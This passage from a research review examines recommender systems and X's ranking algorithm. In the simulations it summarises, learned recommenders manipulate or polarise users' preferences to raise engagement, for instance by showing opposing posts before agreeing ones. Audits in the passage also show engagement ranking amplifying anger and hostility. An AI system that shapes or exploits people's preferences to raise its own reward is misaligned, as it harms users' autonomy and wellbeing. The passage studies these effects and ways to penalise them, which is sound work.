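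The rules make different predictions that a platform could check. Under mere exposure with softmax recommendations, ratings should stay fairly steady even as the content changes, while under operant conditioning they should rise and fall repeatedly. Music services are a good place to test them, according to *Ex2Vec* (2023), which models users and songs using the mere-exposure effect. People replay songs far more often than they rewatch films, and each play is short and costs little.

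## A simulated recommender that moves users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy

Curmei and colleagues designed their recommender by hand to shift users' tastes. Other researchers have built simulations in which a recommender can learn a similar tactic through training. In one by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender learned to change simulated users' preferences because users with the new preferences engaged more.

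### Why some preferences bring more engagement

A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may respond more than people with mild ones. Some people also choose more predictably, so fewer recommendations miss. If a system is rewarded for total engagement over a long period, moving a user towards such preferences increases its reward whenever the engagement gained later exceeds the engagement lost during the change, even if the user is no better off.

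Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having this incentive and acting on it. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the system's score, and hidden if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. For a myopic recommender, the incentive to change users can be present but hidden, because its reward doesn't include the later benefits of changing them.

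They illustrated this with a simulated news service. The recommender puts an article on one topic at the top of the page and tries to predict which topic the user will click. Each time a type of user is shown a topic, that type's interest in it increases, because they presumed that the illusory truth effect extends to interest. Users also return more often if the top article interests them, and less often if it doesn't.

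Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with repeated copying of the best performers among 20 recommenders. Copying made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of user. When the two methods were equally accurate, copying caused larger changes than ordinary training only once accuracy exceeded 60%. This suggests that a recommender must predict well before it can benefit from changing its audience.

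Krueger and colleagues stress that users' interests would have changed in this simulation under any recommender. They found that a different training method increased the change, although the score was the same.

### Provoking users before agreeing with them

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a recommender a long horizon from the start. They define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to maximise long-term engagement. A recommender exploits the possibility of user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

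Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. When a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking posts from their own side rises, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, and they call it greatly simplified.

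If the recommender shows this user only left-wing posts, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.40 = 12. Suppose that showing eight right-wing posts first raises the chance of a click on each left-wing post from 40% to 75%. The expected number of clicks is then 8 × 0.10 = 0.8 from the right-wing posts and 22 × 0.75 = 16.5 from the left-wing posts that follow, or about 17 in total.

The system learned this kind of strategy through Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. It showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts in the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts until the halfway point, and mainly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use a polarising strategy on the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't change.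 The same phases appeared with users who were not in the training data.

A much simpler recommender earned a similar reward by choosing sources at random for the first ten posts and then staying with whichever had done best. For Kasirzadeh and Evans this adds to the concern, since training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy although a less harmful one was almost as good. It also means that avoiding manipulation would have reduced engagement only slightly here. The comparison is imperfect because the simpler recommender also showed partisan users about three opposing posts by chance.

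Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. In their simulation, the chance of a click changes, and a change in any of these could raise it.

### Carroll's simulated users

Carroll and colleagues model both preferences and content as points on a circle, so each is an angle between 0° and 360°. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. This is 1 when they match, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

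At each step, the recommender shows a mix of content, called a slate, and the user picks an item from it. The chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by e^(β × match), where *match* is the cosine and β measures how predictably the user chooses. This is the same softmax formula as before, applied to the user's choices instead of the recommender's. With β at 4, a user offered equal amounts of a perfect match and an item at a right angle picks the match 98% of the time.

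Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's preference. β has a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If a slate contains all content in equal amounts, the choice rule gives an average engagement of about 0.45 per step for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°. The second user engages almost twice as much only because that user picks well-matched items more reliably.

Preferences change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to want. Users expect future slates to contain even more of whatever is most common now. The simulation cubes each topic's current share and rescales the results, so a user who sees 60% football and 40% cookery expects about 77% football. Users then tend to adopt preferences that score well on the engagement they expect, with 90% of the weight given to how their present preferences would rate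 it and 10% to how the new ones would. A user who expects almost nothing but football therefore has a reason to start liking it.

The users started with preferences around 130°, between a lower peak at 80° and a higher one at 270°. With random recommendations, their preferences tended to drift to the nearer, lower peak. The long-horizon recommender moved them to the higher peak and concentrated them there. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but much less strongly.

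Both recommenders used the same learning algorithm but gave different weight to later rewards. The discount factor γ was 0.99 for the long-horizon version and 0 for the myopic one. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues supplied estimates of each user's preferences, calculated from the true rules of the simulation. They note that this would not change which strategy is best, but a commercial recommender would have to find that strategy without these estimates.

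### Judging the same choices by different preferences

The long-horizon recommender looks better when judged by engagement alone, because engagement with each item depends on the preferences the user has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues therefore also rated the chosen items by the preferences the user had at the start and by those the same user would have formed under random recommendations.

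Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270°, and the user picks an item at 270°. The item scores 1 by the user's current preferences but cos 140° = −0.77 by their initial ones. If random recommendations would have moved the user's preferences to 80°, the item scores cos 190° = −0.98 by those preferences.

The table gives the total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated sequences. The penalised versions, explained below, received a reward that included all three ratings.

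| How the chosen items are rated | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum (from unrounded figures) | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% compared with myopic training. However, its score fell from 1.99 to −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences, so users ended up choosing items that, on average, they would originally have been indifferent to. They would have slightly disliked these items if their preferences had developed under random recommendations.

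*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the general problem with systems that can change what people want. The same outcome can be good by one set of people's preferences and bad by another, and existing methods of training AI systems to follow preferences may reward those systems for influencing people in questionable ways.

### The penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues next trained recommenders to maximise the expected total, over all steps, of

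*x* · *u*(now) + ν₁ × *x* · *u*(initial) + ν₂ × *x* · *u*(random)

Here *x* is the item the user picks, and each *u* is a set of preferences. The dot stands for how well the item matches the preferences, measured in this simulation by the cosine.

- *x* · *u*(now) is ordinary engagement.
- *x* · *u*(initial) rates the item by the preferences the user started with, so the system loses reward if it leads users to things they would not have wanted then.
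- *x* · *u*(random) rates the item by the preferences the user would now have after random recommendations. It allows for some change over time.
- ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third ratings count. In the experiments, all three had equal weight.

The formula is equivalent to a penalty, although it contains no minus sign. Carroll and colleagues define the distance from each comparison as engagement minus the rating under the comparison preferences. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement gives a third of the sum of the three ratings, which is the equally weighted objective divided by three.

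In the example above, the item at 270° scores 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75 on the penalised objective. If the user had stayed at 130° and picked an item there, the score would be 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64. Engagement is 1 in both cases, so only the penalised objective gives a higher score for leaving the user's preferences alone.

Penalised long-horizon training raised the score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, slightly below its level with ordinary myopic training. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably notice it. The penalised version's high sum is weaker evidence of success than it may seem, because its training maximised that same sum.

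The penalised myopic recommender achieved more engagement than the unpenalised one, 6.20 against 5.71. This is possible because a myopic system maximises only the next response, which may not produce the highest total. Carroll and colleagues describe the behaviour of penalised myopic systems as somewhat arbitrary, so the gain may not carry over to other settings.

The penalty doesn't directly measure how far preferences have moved. If a user's preferences move from 130° to 270° and they pick an item at 200°, halfway between, they would rate it the same before and after, so the measured distance from their initial preferences is zero despite the large shift. The distance can also be negative, as it was for the penalised long-horizon recommender, whose users chose items that suited their initial preferences better (6.21) than their current ones (5.28).

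### Estimating preferences from choices

A real platform records what people choose from a slate, but not the preferences behind the choice. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to infer preferences that would explain each user's next choice under an assumed choice rule. The network could then simulate how users would respond to a recommender they had never used, by repeatedly predicting a choice and adding it to the history.

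The researchers used this model to evaluate recommenders and to train new ones. In evaluation, the model made the unpenalised long-horizon recommender from the table look much less harmful than it was.

| Unpenalised long-horizon recommender | True score | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.05 |

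The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, so it could help an operator choose between them, but its estimates would be a poor basis for deciding whether either was acceptable. Carroll and colleagues warn that predictions can become less accurate when a new recommender causes behaviour unlike that in the training histories. A recommender that moves users to unusual preferences is likely to cause such behaviour.

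A recommender trained without the penalty, using only the model's imperfect predictions of users' responses, still manipulated the original simulated users. It scored 6.40 on engagement but −1.24 when judged by the users' initial preferences. With the penalty, it scored 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences.

### An environment where manipulation pays

Carroll and colleagues chose the two peaks in β so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from shifting preferences. They acknowledge this and say that not all real settings will reward such shifts. They wanted to test whether their method could detect and reduce harmful shifts, so they needed a simulation where such shifts occurred.

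The results therefore show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use the incentive where it exists, but not how often it exists or how strong it is. If β were the same everywhere and the platform had equal amounts of all content, every direction on the circle would be equally easy to satisfy, and the recommender would gain nothing from this particular shift.

The simulated users also have to pick something from every slate, and they can't leave. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding an option to choose nothing. This could matter a great deal, because a real recommender that tries to change people's tastes by showing them unfamiliar content may lose them before it succeeds.

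### The assumed psychology

The simulation's rule for how preferences change comes from economic theory, and Carroll and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their results would hold for real people. They expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, partly through beliefs about the world. But the network that infers preferences doesn't need to be given this rule, because it learns from recorded choices how preferences change.

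However, it needs a choice rule. When the researchers gave it a somewhat inaccurate rule, its predictions remained close to the best possible, but larger errors in the rule made them worse. The researchers argue that an operator could notice a bad choice rule because it would predict actual choices poorly.

Curmei and colleagues object that the paper doesn't discuss whether people who use recommenders actually adopt convenient preferences. They argue that starting from an established psychological effect would have made it possible to identify when the simulated users behave as they would under, for example, mere exposure. This criticism is about how realistic the simulated users are. Other rules for how users' preferences change might also reward a recommender for shifting them.

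The incentive to shift users' preferences can be weaker if users react to the drift. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. In the model from a related paper, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), the platform earns least when users respond to drift by consuming less. A long-horizon recommender facing such users would have a reason to avoid noticeable shifts, but it would still have an incentive to cause changes that people don't notice or don't mind.

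### Whether a random feed shows natural change

Carroll and colleagues call the preference changes that occur under random recommendations "natural preference shifts". Ideally, they would compare a recommender's effects with how preferences would develop if people knew about all the available content and had full control over their own development. Nobody can observe such people, so the researchers use a random feed, which at least removes the recommender's influence over what users see next.

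A random feed still influences people. In the simulation, it moved users' preferences from around 130° towards 80°, where their choices were more predictable. Its content also depends on the platform's catalogue. If 70% of the catalogue is football, the feed will be mostly football, and the preferences users form will partly reflect decisions about what to produce or buy. Besides, few people get their news or music from a random feed.

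Both comparisons can also penalise welcome changes. A beginner who learns to enjoy difficult music through well-chosen recommendations may end up far from both their initial taste and the taste a random feed would have produced. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders. They present the two comparisons as a cautious way to identify changes that are probably safe, not a full account of good ones, and say that a system shouldn't try to keep preferences fixed. They combine the measures to hedge against the faults of each.

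*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also measures change against a reference system, but argues that the right reference depends on people's culture and stage of development. In some contexts, the reference may be a system that intervenes as little as possible. This makes the comparison more flexible, but someone still has to decide which reference applies to whom.

### Evidence from real platforms

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also noted that YouTube, Meta and others had improved their recommenders' performance with reinforcement learning. These gains could have come from changing users or from planning better for the preferences users already had.

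Records of past choices can't easily show whether watching something changed a person's tastes or reflected tastes they already had. Someone who watches one crime series after another may have acquired the taste from the first one or had it all along. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which studies Netflix, describes this as a long-standing problem in economics. It points out that platforms can separate the two using experiments that vary recommendations for exploration, because that variation doesn't simply follow users' tastes.

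*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. Users' responses to the campaign became training data for the recommender, which then changed the mix of categories in their feeds. The changes in engagement lasted beyond the campaign. This is evidence from real users that a recommender can make a temporary influence persist. It doesn't establish that the recommender changed preferences to earn more reward, because the campaign may have revealed interests that people already had, as the paper acknowledges.

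The incentive also depends on how far into the future a commercial system's reward extends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one deployed recommender whose reward covers the next 4 to 10 hours. Training would not directly reward that system for a change in taste that takes weeks to increase engagement. Its operator could still reward such changes indirectly by comparing several versions over months and keeping those with the most engagement. Copying the best performers had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' simulation.

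## Twitter's ranking algorithm: what people react to and what they say they want

Researchers know what simulated users prefer because they wrote the preferences themselves, but on a real platform they have to ask. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, is a good place to compare people's answers with their behaviour because the company has published its ranking formula and lets users switch to an unranked feed.

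### The formula and its weights

Twitter first released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Arvind Narayanan describes the algorithm as a standard system for predicting engagement, which ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions such as likes, replies and reports. Twitter stores the weights separately from the code because it adjusts them often, so it published them in another file.

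In the first published version, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much as a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon halved the weight of an ordinary reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The table compares some of the revised weights with those that X published in August 2026.

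| Predicted action | Revised 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −43 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of giving negative feedback. With the 2023 weights, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 − 0.001 × 74 = 0.111. A post attacking a political party has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.3% chance of negative feedback, so it scores 0.338 and ranks above the photo. With the 2026 weights, the attack still ranks higher, but by less, scoring 0.091 to the photo's 0.057. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. The attack would rank below the photo under either set of weights if its chance of negative feedback were 0.7%.

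The weights multiply predictions of what one user will do, not counts of what other people have done. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the 2026 code, uses this to correct a popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large weight to have any influence.

### What X has released since 2023

X then did not update the public code for more than two years, until about September 2025, according to a comment in the forum thread *Source code for the X recommendation algorithm*. On 20 January 2026, X published a new system based on the architecture of the language model Grok-1, as PPC Land reports in *X's algorithm source code drops*. The new system still adds up weighted predictions. Another release on 15 May included a version that outsiders could run, but helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm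 again. This time it's one model* notes that the weights remained private.

X published the weights on 13 August 2026, along with more of the code that ranks and filters posts. It did not release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The negative weights also include −59 for muting someone and −31 for blocking someone, according to Social Media Today.

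JOPR describes about 60 predictions for each post and several adjustments after the sum. For example, the system multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and progressively lowers the scores of further posts by the same author. It also adds 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing, so a predicted minute adds as much to the score as a 48% chance of a like. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the fact that the algorithm apparently gave no credit for pausing on a post while scrolling, because people can't help looking at some content that they would never share.

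The weights keep changing. Mick, an X user who follows the public code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by about December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. The same release also appears to stop giving posts credit for replies if X has labelled them as fishing for replies, though the setting that finally turns this on is not in the public code.

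Published weights show which reactions the company rewards, but they aren't enough to work out which posts reach the top of people's feeds. That also depends on what people post and on the trained models, which Twitter withheld in 2023 because releasing them would have violated users' privacy.

### An audit of 806 timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and asked people about the posts in both. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis, and published the study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, as a preprint in 2023 and later in a journal.

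Earlier research had found that emotional and hostile posts attract more engagement. That alone doesn't show what a ranking system contributes, because people may have chosen to follow accounts that post such things. Research on YouTube had a similar problem. Later studies found that users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

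Between 11 and 27 February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 adults in the United States through an online platform for paid tasks. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. They installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it recorded the top of their ranked timeline. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the most recent posts from the accounts each participant followed. They left out advertisements and private posts.

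Participants then rated the first ten posts from each timeline, mixed in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was, and how the post made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If they considered a post political, they rated its leaning from far left to far right, and said whether the author expressed hostility towards their political out-group (the side they oppose) and whether the post made them feel better or worse about each side.

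The chronological timeline accounts for whom people chose to follow, but not for which posts they prefer from those accounts. People may prefer the angrier posts but have no way to select them. If so, a ranked feed full of anger might be giving them what they would have picked for themselves. Asking people whether they want to see similar posts helps test this possibility.

### More anger and more hostility

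The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations. A positive number means the ranked timeline had more of the quality. A dash marks measures that apply only to political posts, or results for which the main article gives no number.

| Measure | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | 0.22 | – |
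| Anxiety expressed by the author | 0.23 | – |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Sadness felt by the reader | 0.09 | – |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | 0.12 | – |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 | – |
| Strength of political leaning | – | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards an out-group | – | 0.24 |
| Reader's view of their out-group | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | – | 0.08 |
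| Reader wants to see such posts | 0.06 | −0.18 |

All of these differences remain statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The largest differences are in anger. If ratings followed a normal curve, a difference of 0.75 would mean that a randomly chosen political post from the ranked timeline was angrier than one from the chronological timeline about 70% of the time.

The ranked timeline made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the three negative emotions. They reasoned that platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back, and that pleasant feelings should bring people back.

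Readers' own politics could have skewed their judgements of an author's mood or hostility, so the researchers also asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions about each post. GPT-4 was given only the text and has its own biases, but its answers led to similar conclusions.

### Time spent and posts wanted

Overall, participants wanted posts like those in the ranked timeline more often than those in the chronological one, but they wanted the ranked timeline's political posts less often. Both differences are small. On the same assumption about the ratings, the difference of −0.18 for political posts means that a ranked post would be rated higher than a chronological one about 45% of the time.

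Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. Despite this clear advantage in time spent, people rated the ranked timeline barely better overall and worse for politics.

The audit has several limits. Its participants were younger than a national sample of Twitter users (53% were aged 18 to 34, against 33%) and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). They rated every post, though they would normally have scrolled past many. The ranked timeline can also include posts from strangers, so the comparison combines the effects of reordering posts and adding new ones. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked timeline has shown them, and authors may learn to write what it ranks highly.

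The survey recorded how people felt just after reading each post, so it can't show whether their views of the other side changed for longer. Testing that requires an experiment that changes people's feeds for weeks.

Two later studies suggest that the pattern continued after the rebranding. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes research by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who surveyed 715 X users about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored posts in each user's two feeds for the same values. According to the passage that 404 Media quotes in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, posts from followed accounts reflected users' values, but the algorithm was more likely to give prominence to posts at odds with those values.

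*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used automated accounts instead of people. For left-leaning accounts, the ranked feed contained 80% more toxic content than the chronological one, while right-leaning accounts showed no significant difference. Results like these can't show what real users want. A common criticism of automated audits, mentioned in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), is that the algorithm may simply reflect preferences it has learned from people.

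### Ranking the same posts by what users want

Milli and colleagues tested a different ranking by building a third timeline from the roughly 20 posts that each participant had rated. A post scored 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring posts formed the timeline, with ties broken at random. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to its details in advance.

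The new timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked timeline, and more happiness. It also contained fewer partisan posts, but almost all of the reduction was in posts by the side the participant opposed. It was less hostile mainly because fewer posts attacked the participant's own side, while the share attacking the other side stayed about the same. Participants' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the new timeline and Twitter's.

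Ranking by stated preferences could therefore show people more content that agrees with them. On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement favoured people's own racial or religious group, while their stated preferences did not. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, so asking them to reflect would not remove the bias.

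The pool of posts was small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of it. Participants might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if there had been more of them. Many posts tie because there are only three possible scores, so the rule for breaking ties can change the timeline a lot. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards an out-group, the timeline became much less hostile without increasing the amount of content from the participant's own side.

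### Why hostile posts draw reactions

Lerman cites research on negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to negative information than to positive information and to believe it more readily. She argues that people have this bias because overlooking a threat can be catastrophic, while overlooking good news usually isn't. A similar tendency may help hostility between groups spread. Milli and colleagues cite research in which users were more likely to share posts that criticised the opposing side than posts that praised their own.

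Psychologists William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues have argued that people learn from others with a bias towards prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information. This bias may have been useful in small communities, but an algorithm that maximises attention would exploit it. The Twitter audit supports part of this account, since the ranked timeline contained more emotion and hostility than a timeline based only on the accounts people chose to follow, or one based on their ratings, would have.

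The formula did not measure attention or identify why anyone reacted. People may reply to a hostile post because it alarms them, because they enjoy it or because they think it needs an answer, and the formula would reward all of these replies equally. Stanford HAI reports that users in the 2026 study were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, so a system that learns from engagement could count their objections as signs of interest.

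### Wanting to stop and carrying on

Negativity bias helps to explain which posts people react to, and present bias affects how long they stay. Present bias is the tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight over later ones, which leads people to do things they had planned not to do and will later regret. Economists such as O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled it in the 1990s.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which people who could set limits on their future screen time used social media substantially less. Someone with perfect self-control would have no use for such limits. Using a model of habits and self-control, the economists estimated from the results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the model, but it implies that a large part of the time a platform records is time that people would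 have preferred to limit.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine what happens when a platform treats time spent on it as a sign of satisfaction. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user. The user sees a stream of items, and four quantities describe what happens:

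- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as that self still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user could do elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants to continue.
- *p* is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

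A session has two parts. At first the reflective self is getting something out of it. This part lasts 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W*. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. The totals are:

- average session length = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)
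- average value to the user = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The reflective self knows all this and decides whether to open the app. If the average value is negative, the user stays away.

With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the first part of the session lasts five items and is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The next table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

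| Moreishness *p* | Average session length | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 items | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 6.0 items | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 7.0 items | 0.5 |
| 0.71 | 7.5 items | 0 |
| 0.75 | User stays away | 0 |

As content becomes more moreish, sessions get longer while the user gets less from them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero value. If moreishness rises slightly above that level, the user abruptly quits, which would surprise a platform that had only seen its engagement figures improve.

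The platform could also have reached an average of seven items by offering content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. With *p* at 0 and *q* at about 0.86, the average session lasts seven items and is worth 3.5 to the user instead of 0.5. Average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to work out which change it has made. A platform with no interest in profit would have the same problem if it judged success by time spent.

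More moreish content can be better for the user, up to a point. Suppose that *v* also rises by 0.8 × *p*, because gripping items tend to be better. The user's value then increases from 2.5 to 3.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, so over that range engagement is a good guide to what helps the user. Above 0.5, the value declines, reaching zero at a *p* of about 0.86, when sessions average nearly 11 items.

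The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured *p* and *q* on Twitter. It assumes that users correctly anticipate their own impulsive behaviour, but Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Such people would keep opening the app after its value to them had become negative. The model also leaves out habits, which could make *p* rise with use.

### Steering a feed by refusing to engage

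A user who understands the problem might try to train the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies when this would work. In its model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. One of the paper's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Once one of the singer's songs starts, the person listens for a long time.

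Suppose this listener plays an average of 10 songs after accepting the singer's music and 4 after accepting calm music. If they always accept both, the system has no reason to offer calm music. That changes only if they accept the singer's music less than 40% of the time, so that offering it leads to fewer than 4 songs on average. Refusing the singer's music this often makes it less rewarding for the system and also reveals which kind of user the listener is.

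With each refusal, the listener gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali shows that users can steer the system if they look further ahead than a critical horizon. Users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the system's objective instead. The critical horizon can be long, partly because other users who want the tempting content influence what the system offers by default. People with strong present bias, who have most to gain from steering, are therefore the least likely to manage it.

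In the model, the horizon is considerably shorter if users can signal disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click. X's "not interested" button is similar, and its large negative weight suggests that using it could noticeably influence later predictions. Narayanan recommended spending some time teaching the 2023 system this way. Shirali's model has only two kinds of content and assumes that the system correctly infers users' strategies, so it can't be used to estimate how many clicks a real feed would take.

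### Whether people's answers are a better guide

All of this assumes, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, that the reflective self's wishes are the ones that count. But what people say they want can be biased too. A survey answer doesn't commit people to anything, so they may give the one that sounds respectable. Someone who enjoys political quarrels, or who relaxes with silly videos after work, may say they want to see fewer of them. A company that followed such answers could end up with a respectable feed that people don't open, and its users might not be better off.

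The way researchers ask about preferences can also affect the answers. Participants in the Twitter audit gave their preferences while also rating posts for anger and hostility, which may have made them more critical than they would be when scrolling.

The audit offers some evidence that participants' answers did not just reflect a wish to look respectable. If they had mainly wanted to appear fair-minded, they should have rejected attacks on either side. Instead, ranking by their answers removed attacks on their own side and kept about the same share of attacks on the other. Perhaps many people consider hostility towards the other party respectable, in which case wanting to look respectable would not lead them to reject it.

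Asking people about their general values instead of single posts has a similar weakness. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people set weights on the values they wanted their feed to express. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. However, choosing values from a list encourages people to describe who they would like to be. Epstein, whose team built a browser extension that ranks posts by users' values, warns that such feeds could do little more than reflect personal tastes.

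People's behaviour and their answers about what they want can mislead in different ways, so a disagreement between them is informative even if neither is right. For political posts on Twitter, the ranking that held people's attention for longer also selected posts they were less likely to say they wanted. Some of that gap may come from polite answers, but a company that measured only engagement would not know the gap existed.

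## Switching X's algorithmic feed on and off

Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to individual posts, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether weeks of using a ranked feed change what people think. Their field experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran in the summer of 2023 and compared X's ranked "For you" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. Users could already switch between the two, so the researchers could assign people to a feed without the company's help.

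### Who took part and where they started

The polling company YouGov recruited members of its American panel who said they used X at least several times a month. In July, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, during which each person was randomly assigned to one of the two feeds. They were promised $2.50 for using that feed and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 completed about seven weeks later.

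Before the experiment, 76% of these participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment kept about half of each group on the feed they already used and switched the other half.

| Starting feed | Assigned to chronological | Assigned to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 | 580 |
| Algorithmic | 1,841 | 1,918 |

Gauthier and colleagues compared people only with others who started with the same feed. The first row shows the effect of switching the algorithm on, and the second shows the effect of switching it off.

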